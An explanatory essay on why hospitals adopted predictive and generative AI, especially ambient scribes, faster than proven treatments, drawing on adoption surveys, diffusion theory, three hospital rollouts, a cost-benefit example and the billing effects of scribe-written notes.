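# Why hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt AI before the evidence, and what this predicts for AI agents

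## The slow spread of proven care and the fast spread of AI

Hospitals are slow to adopt new treatments, even after good trials have shown that the treatments work. Many of the same hospitals have adopted artificial intelligence quickly, mostly before anyone had tested whether it helps patients. By 2024, about seven in ten American hospitals ran software that predicts, for example, which patients will get worse, and almost a third had generative AI, which writes text, in their record systems. Researchers disagree about why this happened, and some doubt that the contrast is as large as it looks. The question also matters for police forces, law firms, banks, government departments and airlines, which have a reputation for caution too and are now deciding what to do about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

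### Where the 17 years come from

People who want to show that medicine is slow usually cite the figure that research takes 17 years, on average, to reach clinical practice. The figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), in which Balas and Boren, at the University of Missouri, added up the delays between a finished study and a treated patient. They took these delays from separate studies, and nobody had followed a set of treatments for 17 years.

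Uptake is the largest part of the delay. Balas and Boren chose nine procedures supported by landmark trials, including flu vaccination, mammography, eye exams for people with diabetes and clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. For each one, they divided the current rate of use by the number of years since the trial. The flu vaccination trial was in 1968, and a 1997 report put use at 55%, an average rise of about 1.9 percentage points a year. The average for the nine procedures was 3.2 points a year. At that pace, a procedure starting from zero takes 15.6 years to reach half of the patients who should get it.

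Of the 15.6 years from publication to patient care, getting the evidence into review articles and textbooks takes at least 6.3. Subtracting 6.3 from 15.6 leaves 9.3 years for the evidence to get from textbooks to patients. The steps before publication add about a year and a half, which brings the total to 17 years. One study that Balas and Boren cite put the wait between a paper's acceptance and its appearance in print at 316 days in 1982 and 206 days in 1992.

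Redoing this calculation from the paper's own table shows how widely the rates behind the average vary. Use of clot-dissolving drugs rose by about 1 percentage point a year, a rate at which a treatment takes some 45 years to reach half its patients. Cholesterol screening rose by nearly 6 points a year, which shortens the time to under nine years. The method also assumes that uptake rises in a straight line and that nobody received the treatment before the trial was published. The 50% threshold is a choice too, and Balas and Boren themselves ask whether it is good enough to count as success.

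The estimate that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice became a fixture of health policy papers after the Institute of Medicine, an influential American advisory body, gave it as "about 15 to 20 years" in *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001). *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) examined the evidence behind the estimate and found 23 papers that measured delays in medical research, few of them comparable. Some measured from the date an ethics committee approved a study, others from when a chemist first made a drug. Some measured up to a clinical guideline, others to market approval, and one to a paper's 25th citation. Three groups each arrived at 17 years but measured different parts of the process, so their agreement is mostly coincidence.

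Of the 23 papers, only the one by Balas and Boren followed research all the way into practice. It added up the delays along the way, and Morris and colleagues objected that for one of them it used 6 years, the low end of a study's range of 6 to 13 years. With the full range, the total becomes 17 to 23 years.

The number has two larger problems as a comparison with AI. First, it covers only treatments that a trial had already supported, so it can't show that doctors wait for evidence before adopting a treatment. Morris and colleagues mention lidocaine, which doctors gave to heart attack patients as a preventive measure for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective. In the same field, clot-dissolving drugs did work, but it took years for them to become a standard recommendation. Doctors adopted an unproven drug faster than a proven one long before they were offered AI, which suggests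 that part of the puzzle isn't specific to AI.

Another problem with comparing "17 years" to "two years" is that Balas and Boren counted patients who got a procedure, while the headline figures for AI count hospitals that have bought a product, which is an earlier stage of adoption. A hospital that installed a mammography machine in 1983 would have shown up at once in a survey of hospitals, but 15 years later it could still have been missing most of the women it ought to have screened.

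### What hospitals are buying

Nearly all of this software connects to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's central system for records and orders. Most hospitals buy their EHR from a large vendor, and the best known is Epic.

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, with the patient's consent, and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Before scribes, the clinician typed the note during the visit or in the evening.

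A predictive model estimates the chance of some event from data in a patient's record, such as age, lab results and past admissions. Hospitals typically use these models to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or of a patient on an ordinary ward suddenly getting worse. The same technique can estimate how likely a patient is to miss an appointment. Hospitals have had simple versions for decades, and federal surveys count models built with traditional statistics along with machine learning, so some of the AI in the official figures uses fairly old methods.

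Clinical decision support is a wider category that covers any software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care, including drug-interaction warnings, reminders that a patient is due for a vaccine and newer tools that answer medical questions in plain language. A risk score becomes decision support once it appears on a doctor's screen. Simple prompts to doctors have some of the best evidence. Balas and Boren cite a pooled analysis of 33 studies, with 1,547 clinicians and 54,693 patients, in which such prompts increased preventive care by 13.1%. The gain ranged from 5.8% for Pap smears to 18.3% for flu shots. In 2000, Balas and Boren were still having to argue for vigorous use of these prompts, which they thought could save thousands of lives a year.

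An AI agent is given a goal and works through a series of steps in other programs to reach it. A hospital agent might look up a patient's insurance, fill in the insurer's approval form, attach the relevant notes, submit it and book the scan once the approval arrives. A tool is assistive AI if a professional reviews its output before it takes effect, and autonomous AI if the output takes effect without anyone reviewing each case. A scribe is assistive because a clinician has to sign the note. An agent can be either, because hospitals can require a person to approve every step, only the last, or none. Health system executives told the consultancy Deloitte that generative and agentic AI would take 19% of their technology budgets in the coming year, according to the trade site HIT Consultant (2026).

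### Accurate, useful, or good for patients

A vendor's claim that one of these tools works can be at any of three levels, and much of the argument about medical AI comes from people confusing the levels.

The lowest level is accuracy, meaning whether the sepsis score picks out the patients who go on to develop sepsis, or whether the note records what the patient said. Accuracy is the easiest thing to test, because researchers can use old records without affecting anyone's care, but a good result in one setting may not hold in another. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote multiple-choice medical questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The medicine in the questions stayed the same, yet the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. Those models were from 2025 or earlier,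 and current ones may do better, but the risk that test results won't carry over is why hospitals need local validation, in which they check a tool's accuracy on their own patients. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that researchers rated notes from ambient scribes lower than notes written by human clinicians, especially for thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

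The next measure is the effect on work, which includes minutes spent typing, exhaustion and the number of visits in a day. A multisite study in *JAMA* found that AI scribes were linked to small savings in documentation time (Mass General Brigham, *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*).

The highest level is outcome evidence, which shows that a tool changes what happens to patients. A little of it exists. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called a hospital's emergency team when a model flagged a patient. The team went out more often, and fewer inpatients died. This is an association, so other changes in the hospital could explain some of the drop in deaths, but mortality is the right outcome to measure.

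A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good one at the next. Even a very accurate sepsis score saves a life only if the alert reaches someone who wasn't already worried about the patient, that person acts on it, the antibiotics arrive sooner as a result, and the extra hour or two makes a difference. Similarly, saving doctors time doesn't necessarily help patients. A doctor who saves ten minutes with an AI scribe can spend them listening or fit in another appointment, and KFF Health News lists which will happen as an open question.

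Few AI medical devices appear to have been tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications matching every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 5, 2025. Of 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and 3 had a study of patient-centered outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The count is a little harsh, because the search could easily miss a trial registered under another product name, and nobody should expect direct evidence that a program for sharpening scans lowers mortality. But the count covers only the more heavily regulated end of the market, since most AI scribes and scheduling algorithms fall outside FDA oversight.

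### How many hospitals have AI

Adoption is an institution's decision to buy or install a tool. Use is the share of eligible staff who work with the tool, or of eligible cases in which it does its job. Hospital surveys often label adoption figures as "use", because the person filling in the form knows what the hospital has installed but may not know how many doctors open it.

The wording of the question matters just as much. HIT Consultant reports two surveys on generative AI in billing and collections. In one, of 519 finance executives, 80% of health systems were "exploring, piloting, or implementing" it in 2025. In the other, 37% were using it. Both figures could be right, because the first includes health systems that were only exploring or piloting it.

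The best national data on hospitals' use of AI come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues analyzed in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of US hospitals had predictive models or other AI (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the tools for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning whether a tool performs worse for some groups of patients than for others (Tradeoffs, 2025, *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias*).

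Hospitals that tested their models were more likely to have built them instead of using the EHR vendor's, to have higher margins and to belong to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals also tested billing and outpatient follow-up models less than clinical ones, perhaps because administrative software looks harmless. But Nong told the Association of Health Care Journalists, in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, that billing and scheduling tools can end up "building barriers to care". For example, a clinic that trusts a no-show prediction may double-book the patients who have the most trouble getting there.

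Federal government analysts then added a second year of data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals had predictive AI inside the EHR in 2023 and 71% did in 2024. It also separates hospitals that test all or most of their models from those that test only a few. The first row of the table covers all hospitals that answered, and the other rows cover only hospitals that had predictive AI.

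| Share of hospitals that... | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| have predictive AI in the EHR | 66% | 71% |
| test all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| test only some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| test all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| test only some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are very close to the 2023 rows for "all or most", which suggests that the *Health Affairs* figures leave out hospitals that tested only a few of their models. If so, the widely repeated claim that four in ten hospitals don't test their AI is too strong for 2023, when 80% tested at least some of it for accuracy. Testing also improved quickly, with bias testing up 13 points in one year. But in 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, even though their hospitals considered them the best informed about technology. All the answers are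 self-reported, and only 51% of hospitals replied. More important, a hospital could truthfully report testing every model for accuracy and bias without having learned whether any patient was better off.

Adoption varied widely among hospitals. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a system had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Adoption was 96% among hospitals with more than 400 beds and 59% among those with fewer than 100. Ninety percent of hospitals using the market-leading EHR vendor had predictive AI, compared with half of other hospitals.

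The surprising speed is in particular AI products, above all administrative ones. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify billing rose from 36% to 61% in a single year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The share using it to predict which inpatients are at risk, the most medical of the common applications, had little room to grow at 92% and stayed flat. The 25-point rise for billing is almost eight times the average yearly pace of Balas and Boren's nine procedures. Predictive AI as a whole grew by only 5 points, about as fast as cholesterol screening spread.

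Generative AI has also spread quickly. A *JAMA Network Open* study of the 2024 edition of the same survey, with answers from 2,174 hospitals, found that 31.5% had already integrated generative AI with their EHR less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. Becker's Hospital Review based its headline, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, on both groups, though some hospitals may not carry out their plans. The remaining 43.7% had no plans, expected to wait years or weren't sure. Hospitals that already had predictive AI were 26 percentage points more likely to be in the early groups, according to the urgent care journal JUCM.

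More recent figures come from smaller or less open samples. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* reports that the market-research firm KLAS found ambient speech tools at 79% of the organizations it surveyed, with clinical decision support still mostly in pilots. Another research firm polled executives at 120 health systems in 2026 and found that 75% had at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. The share with any AI can't be lower than the share with one kind of AI, so the samples must differ, and differences of a few points between such surveys mean little. Among hospitals on Epic's EHR, where the data are better, 62.6% had an ambient scribe in 2025. Scribe adoption is high on any of these counts, but Deloitte found that about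 30% of health systems were running generative AI at scale in selected areas and 2% across the whole organization, according to HIT Consultant.

### The complaint that evaluation lags

In April 2026, Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto, computer scientists who work on medical AI, argued in *Nature Medicine* against adopting AI before the evidence. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that researchers have mostly measured how well algorithms perform on old or carefully controlled data, and that good results there don't guarantee that clinicians will use a tool or that it will do any good. They partly blame research funding, which may reward novelty and performance scores over finding out whether patients got healthier. They want more randomized trials, studies of outcomes that matter to patients, monitoring after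 a tool goes live and stricter reporting rules.

AI scribes are the clearest example of adoption before evidence. Studies often establish only that clinicians like a tool, as Wiens points out in ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026).

If an AI scribe saves doctors some typing and does no harm, their satisfaction may be all the evidence a hospital needs to buy one. A scribe looks more like a dictation service than a drug, and hospitals don't run a randomized trial before they change their phone system. But people disagree about whether scribes are harmless. Writing a note is one of the ways a doctor thinks through a case, and Wiens and others worry that handing it over could change how clinicians process what they hear and how medical students learn to reason. Asking doctors whether they enjoy the software can't settle that. The comparison with a phone system was never very good for a predictive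 model used to decide whom the emergency team visits.

### Five explanations

Clinicians were worn out, largely by paperwork, and hospital managers may have bought AI to relieve them without waiting for trials. Money may have mattered more, since software that documents visits more fully can raise what a hospital bills, and some purchases fit easily into existing budgets. Hospitals may also have been pushed by the vendors that already ran their records and could add AI to them, and by seeing rival hospitals sign up. They may have skipped the evidence because, for most of this software, no regulator or insurer asked for any. Adoption may also be somewhat slower than it looks, because purchases and pilots are counted as if doctors were using the tools on every patient.

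## The view that overworked clinicians wanted relief

Managers who bought ambient AI scribes usually say they did so because paperwork was wearing their doctors out. In *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues (2024) studied activity logs from 200,081 American outpatient physicians on Epic's EHR. They stopped counting time whenever a doctor went five seconds without using the mouse or keyboard. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the average doctor spent 5.8 hours working in the record. About 2.5 of those hours fell before or after clinic or on days with no appointments. Writing notes took 2.3 hours, more than any other task. Even a scribe that wrote perfect notes would therefore leave doctors with the other 60% of the work, such as reading charts, ordering tests and answering messages.

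*Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* cites research in which doctors with too little time for documentation had nearly three times the odds of burnout, meaning exhaustion from work or detachment from it. *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) reports that 41.9% of the nearly 19,000 physicians in an American Medical Association survey had at least one symptom of burnout in 2025, down from 48.2% in 2023. The doctors named poor record systems and excessive administrative work among their most common sources of stress.

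Burnout costs hospitals money when doctors quit. Hamidi, Bohman and colleagues surveyed 472 Stanford physicians in 2013 and checked two years later who was still there, for *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden* (2018). Of those who had reported burnout, 21% had left, compared with 10% of the rest. Recruiting and setting up a replacement cost between $268,000 and $957,000. At Stanford's rates, a hospital with 1,000 doctors would lose about 29 to burnout every two years and pay between $8 million and $27 million to replace them. Robert Wachter, who chairs the medicine department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told KFF Health News that health systems had started out with hard-nosed calculations about scribes and were softening as they realized what recruiting and retaining doctors costs.

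Parts of this argument are weak. The Stanford study shows only an association, and burned-out doctors may leave for reasons a scribe doesn't address. Surveys of doctors' plans also overstate how many will leave. About a third of the 18,719 academic physicians in *Well-Being Parameters and Intention to Leave Current Institution Among Academic Physicians* had at least a moderate intention of leaving, but at Stanford only a quarter of the doctors who said they intended to leave had done so two years later. Burnout rates by specialty also don't fit the pattern we would expect if time in the record were the main cause. Infectious disease doctors spend the most time there, 8.4 hours per eight hours of appointments, yet they have the lowest burnout rate, 23.3%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physician burnout falls for third year in 2025 to 42%*.

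The timing is also a problem for this view, because doctors had been complaining about electronic records for a decade, and burnout was already falling from its pandemic peak when hospitals began buying AI scribes. Exhaustion can explain why hospitals wanted a remedy, but explaining why AI scribes spread so fast requires looking at the product.

### Why a scribe spreads faster than a guideline

Everett Rogers, an American communication scholar, developed the standard theory of why some new ideas and tools spread faster than others. In his theory, what matters most is how potential adopters perceive five attributes, which *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale* (Overbye-Thompson and Hamilton, 2025) defines. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, needs and habits. Complexity is how hard it seems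 to understand or use. Trialability is how easily people can test it before committing. Observability is how easily they can see its results. Complexity slows adoption, and the other four attributes speed it up.

The table compares an AI scribe with a guideline that trials support but doctors adopt slowly, such as advice to offer a cholesterol-lowering drug to more healthy patients.

| Attribute | AI scribe | Prescribing guideline |
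|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | High: the doctor types less that same evening | Low for the doctor: some patients avoid a heart attack years later |
| Compatibility | High if the doctor writes each note afresh, lower if the doctor copies the last one forward | Medium: prescribing is routine, but the advice may go against habit |
| Complexity | Low: record the visit, then edit the draft | Medium: estimate the risk, check for exceptions, persuade a patient who feels fine |
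| Trialability | High: use it for one visit and stop | Low: trying it on ten patients says nothing about whether it works |
| Observability | High: the draft appears within minutes | Low: nobody can point to the heart attack that didn't happen |

Reports from doctors and managers support the scribe column. Scribe training at UC Davis Health takes 11 minutes, according to Axios' *Health systems embrace AI scribes as business booms* (2025). *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products, and nearly all produced a note about a minute after a 15-minute visit. The doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* found the tool easy to use and felt less mental strain, but they disliked the length of the notes, and the tool worked poorly with patients who didn't speak English.

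*Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) is the relevant work for the guideline column. It argues that preventive measures spread slowly partly because people have to act now for a reward that comes much later. Much of medicine brings quicker rewards. *Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis* applies Rogers's five attributes of innovations to drugs that slow the disease and to programs that help young patients move to adult clinics. The drugs do well on all five, partly because a neurologist can try one on a few patients and measure the result.

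Evidence that patients do better isn't one of the five attributes, and it can raise relative advantage only if the adopter notices or cares. So Rogers's theory predicts that a tool that makes a doctor's evening easier will spread quickly whether or not it helps patients, and that a treatment that helps patients but takes more of the doctor's time will spread slowly. Both predictions match what hospitals did.

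It's easy to score an innovation well on Rogers's attributes once everyone knows that it spread. Murcott, in the lecture notes *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, points out that researchers derived the attributes from past cases, although they can also use them to predict. Electronic health records are a hard case for the theory because they took years to install and doctors hated becoming what Wachter calls "grumpy, overworked data scribes". Hospitals adopted them widely anyway, after a 2009 federal law offered them money to do so. Managers evidently buy software even when clinicians dislike it. Clinicians' exhaustion also doesn't explain why AI for billing spread as fast as it did, since the billing department's workload keeps few doctors late at work.

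### Three rollouts

The Cleveland Clinic, which has 23 hospitals, tested several AI scribes and chose the one made by Ambience Healthcare, a San Francisco startup. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Ambience staff, describes the rollout. The contract set a target number of clinicians for each of four waves, starting on March 10, 2025. The first wave was for clinicians who had been piloting other scribes, so that they wouldn't have to go back to typing. The second covered most of the outpatient staff, especially primary care, and the last two covered smaller groups of specialties. The clinic left the most complex specialties until last because the software was still improving there.

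Everyone had to complete training before getting access. Ambience ran the sessions live online three times a day, with one of the clinic's own doctors present. It also staffed a chat line around the clock and answered more than 900 questions there, in an average of two minutes. Department heads had dashboards showing how many of their people had trained and started, and ready-made messages to send to those who hadn't.

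Of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 5,748 attended training and 4,826 used the scribe at least once, most of them within four months. Among those trained, 85% in the large primary care wave tried it, compared with 73% in the complex specialties. A year later, clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times were recording 70% of their eligible visits, and 60% of users agreed that it had made them more likely to stay in practice. The 70% excludes clinicians who tried the scribe a few times and gave up.

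Merlino and colleagues attribute the rapid uptake of scribes largely to demand from clinicians. But the clinic also worked hard to increase that demand, with contract targets, dashboards and reminders from the boss. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville pushed less, so its figures probably better indicate how many clinicians wanted a scribe.

Vanderbilt piloted Microsoft's scribe for eight months, starting with 10 users and growing to about 90, and then bought a license for everybody. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, explain that the goals were to reduce the paperwork burden, support well-being and keep staff. The hospital didn't ask doctors to pay or to see more patients in return. Cutting back on human scribes covered about 40% of the cost. On January 15, 2025, a team of ten turned on access for more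 than 2,400 clinicians at once. Training was optional and mostly consisted of a website with a video and instructions. So few people came to the help booths in the clinics that the staff left them to look for doctors with problems. The help desk received 34 requests about the scribe in two and a half months.

On the first day, 233 Vanderbilt clinicians used the scribe, and by the end of March 1,223 had, about half of those with access. The share of visit notes written with it rose from 4.2% to 20.1%. Vanderbilt surveyed only clinicians who had tried the scribe, and 22% replied. Of those, 90.9% said they would be disappointed to lose it. Some of the clinicians who didn't use it had Android phones, which the software didn't support, or hadn't heard about it. Others found that correcting the draft took longer than writing the note. So there was real demand for relief at Vanderbilt, but at that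 point perhaps half the staff had used the scribe, and only a minority of visits involved it.

The largest early rollout was at The Permanente Medical Group, the Northern California doctors' group of the insurer and hospital system Kaiser Permanente. It offered an AI scribe to 10,000 physicians in late 2023, and 3,442 of them used it in 303,266 visits within ten weeks, according to the AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. By the end of 2024, 7,260 physicians had used it in 2,576,627 visits. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* puts the time saved at nearly 16,000 hours, an average of about 22 seconds a visit. Aaron Tierney, who led the analysis, found the most use in departments that typically have the heaviest documentation and burnout, although infectious disease doctors were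 among the least likely to use it.

Kaiser now provides AI scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians across the country. However, CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health staff there want more safeguards on the recording of appointments.

### Adopting now or waiting for a trial

Hospitals can want relief for their doctors and still be wrong to buy a tool before anyone has tested it properly. Defenders of early buying argue that a doctor reads every draft before signing it, so errors get caught, and that a hospital can end the contract if the tool disappoints. They add that using the tool is the best way to find out whether it works.

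Their best example is Kaiser, which had more than 1,000 physicians use a scribe for ten weeks in 63,000 visits before its national rollout. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes how two members of the quality team read more than 3,600 written comments, doctors corrected the errors they found, and the vendor improved the product in response. On a detailed questionnaire, doctors gave the draft notes an average of 4.35 out of 5, with the lowest marks for thoroughness. Kaiser could not have learned as much about its own specialties by waiting for a trial.

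An example with illustrative numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 doctors who would use a scribe in 2 million visits a year, and the license costs $1 million a year. There's a 60% chance that the relief is real. If it is, it's worth $3 million a year, roughly what the hospital would save by preventing a third of its burnout resignations at the middle of Stanford's cost range. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) puts the overall error rates reported for AI scribes at about 1–3%, so suppose that 1% of drafts, or 20,000 a year, contain an error that matters and that the doctor wouldn't have made. Doctors catch 95% of these errors and 1,000 get into the record. One in a hundred of those harms a patient at a cost of $50,000, for a total of $0.5 million a year.

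A trial would take two years, and a hospital that waits for the result neither gains nor loses anything during that time. Afterwards, the early adopter and the hospital that waited can both act on the result, so only the first two years matter to the comparison. If the relief is real, the early adopter gains $1.5 million a year, or $3 million in total. If it isn't, the early adopter finds out within a year and cancels, having lost $1.5 million. With a 60% chance that the relief is real, the expected value of adopting now is 0.6 × $3 million − 0.4 × $1.5 million, or $1.2 million. Adopting is better than waiting as long as that chance is above one in three.

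The table changes one assumption at a time. Waiting is worth zero in every row.

| Assumption | If the relief is real | If it isn't | Expected value of adopting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch 95% of errors, and the hospital can leave after a year | +$3.0 million | −$1.5 million | +$1.2 million |
| Doctors catch only 60% of errors | −$4.0 million | −$5.0 million | −$4.4 million |
| The hospital is stuck with the tool for five years | +$3.0 million | −$7.5 million | −$1.2 million |

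With these numbers, doctors have to catch about seven in eight errors for adoption to break even. None of the accounts of the three rollouts gives the share they caught. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at Kaiser, told KFF Health News that fabricated statements were "quite rare" and that review is there to catch them. Wachter was less confident, saying "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time". Omissions are probably harder to catch than fabrications, because a doctor can see a wrong sentence on the page but has to remember what is missing. The test of six scribes found omissions even in good notes. Topaz and colleagues also cite lower speech-recognition accuracy for Black patients, so missed errors may affect patients unevenly.

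A hospital could easily fail to notice that it was in the second row. Doctors feel the relief every evening, while harm from a wrong note may show up months later in another clinic, where nobody connects it with the scribe. Vanderbilt found no safety events, but it relied on ordinary incident reports and didn't measure the quality of the notes or any effect on patients. The hospital also doesn't bear all the cost when a patient is harmed. If it counted only the license and the relief, it would value early adoption at $2 million no matter how many errors its doctors missed.

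Permanente switched its AI scribe from Nabla to Abridge between its pilot and its full rollout, and use kept growing, which is good evidence that a hospital can replace one AI scribe with another. Going back to typing would be harder. Vanderbilt had already cut human scribes, and the savings helped pay for the software. The 90.9% of respondents who would be disappointed to lose the tool would also make it hard to withdraw. If trials showed that AI scribes were slightly harmful, the popularity that justified buying them would become the main obstacle to removing them.

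Hospitals had a third option: adopt immediately but give doctors access in random order, using those still waiting as a comparison group. The Cleveland Clinic gave access in waves but ordered them by specialty, so differences between the waves could reflect the specialties rather than the AI. Vanderbilt considered a phased rollout but decided against it, partly because it feared losing momentum. In the example above, making a randomly chosen half of the doctors wait six months would cost the hospital about $325,000 in expected benefit under a flat-fee license, but it would give the hospital its own trial.

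## The view that AI pays for itself through billing and budgets

Money easily explains why AI for billing spread so fast, while clinicians' exhaustion doesn't. Under fee-for-service, insurers pay more for a visit that the record shows to be more complex, so a fuller note can earn more for the same visit. An AI scribe subscription is also easier to fit into a hospital's budget than a new scanner or another nurse. If this view is right, hospitals adopted AI without waiting for trials because they cared about extra revenue, which would appear in their own accounts within months.

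### How a fuller note earns a higher fee

American doctors bill office visits by code. For a patient the practice has seen before, the codes run from 99211 to 99215, for levels 1 to 5. *Outpatient E/M Coding Simplified* (Weida and Weida, 2022) explains the rules, which date from 2021. The doctor can choose the level by the total time spent on the patient that day or by the difficulty of the medical decisions. Difficulty has three parts: the problems the doctor dealt with, the data they reviewed and the risk of the treatment. A visit qualifies for a level if at least two of the three parts meet it.

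Suppose a patient with well-controlled diabetes and high blood pressure comes in for a check-up. The doctor renews the diabetes drug, and they discuss the blood pressure and decide not to change its treatment. Two stable chronic illnesses count as moderately complex problems, and a prescription counts as moderate risk, so this is a level 4 visit. But the doctor writes the note at nine that evening and mentions only the diabetes. One stable illness counts as a low-complexity problem, so only the prescription is at the moderate level, and the hospital bills level 3. A scribe that recorded the conversation would probably have put the blood pressure in the draft, which would have supported level 4 for the same care.

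A longer note does not by itself bring in more money. Before 2021, the number of history and examination items in the note helped to set the billing level, which rewarded padding, but the new rules dropped that count. The costly mistake now is leaving out something that happened. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Charles Frazier, who oversees medical information at Riverside Health, a nine-hospital system in Virginia, gave the example of a doctor who forgets to record discussing a patient's history of chronic lung disease.

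A scribe can also lower a bill. Doctors who bill by time may count the minutes they spend writing the note, and level 4 requires at least 30 minutes. If a scribe takes over five minutes of typing in a 32-minute visit, the billable time drops to 27 minutes and the visit to level 3. The doctor can still bill by the difficulty of the decisions, so the hospital loses revenue only on long visits with simple decisions.

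If the doctor actually managed both illnesses, level 4 is the correct code, and the hospital was underbilling before it had the scribe. If the scribe records a passing remark as a managed problem and the doctor signs the note, the hospital is overbilling, though the insurer receives the same claim.

For a hospital stay, Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, generally pays one sum based on the patient's diagnosis-related group. A complication or second illness can move the patient into a better-paid group, so recording one can bring in far more money than billing a higher visit level. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* reports that an association of insurers found maternity wards recording anemia from blood loss more often, in many cases without a transfusion or other treatment. The association put the added spending at about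 $22 million over 2023 and 2024. Insurers have an interest in finding overbilling, and a doctor may reasonably monitor mild anemia without treating it.

Vendors also see an opportunity in hospital stays. *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product from the scribe company Abridge that checks inpatient claims and payment groups against the recorded bedside conversation before the hospital sends the bill.

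### What twelve visits a month are worth

Medicare sets the fee for each service by multiplying its relative value units by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The factor for most doctors in 2026 is $33.40, according to the Medicare agency CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). A level 3 visit has 2.85 units and a level 4 visit has 4.06. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare Payments* (2026) lists their national fees as $95.19 and $135.61, a gap of $40.42. The patient normally owes a fifth of the fee, so about $8 of the gap comes from the patient or their supplementary insurance.

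Suppose a doctor sees 240 returning patients a month, all at Medicare rates, and an AI scribe moves 5% of those visits from level 3 to level 4. That adds $485 a month from 12 visits. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* reports subscription prices from $99 to more than $600 per physician per month. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Abridge charges about $2,500 a year, or $208 a month. The table compares the $485 with these prices.

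| Monthly license price | Share of the 240 visits that must move up to cover it | Net monthly gain if 5% move up |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 1.0% | $386 |
| $208 | 2.1% | $277 |
| $600 | 6.2% | −$115 |

A hospital that pays the middle price breaks even if the scribe changes about one visit in 47. The calculation leaves out the cost of setting up the software and training people, as well as differences between insurers. Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, and Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, usually pays less.

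Riverside's figures suggest that 5% is a reasonable guess. After it began using Abridge, the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 rose by 4 percentage points and the share at level 5 by 1 point. If all those visits would otherwise have been level 3, the illustrative doctor would bring in about $621 more a month, which covers even a $600 license. Frazier told Healthcare Brew that the change "more than pays for" the scribe. Neither Riverside nor Abridge would disclose the price. The gain at UCSF was smaller, at $3,044 per physician a year, or $254 a month, which is only $46 more than Sacra's estimate of Abridge's price. Holmgren, who led the UCSF study, said the gain is low because office visits aren't where large health systems make their money.

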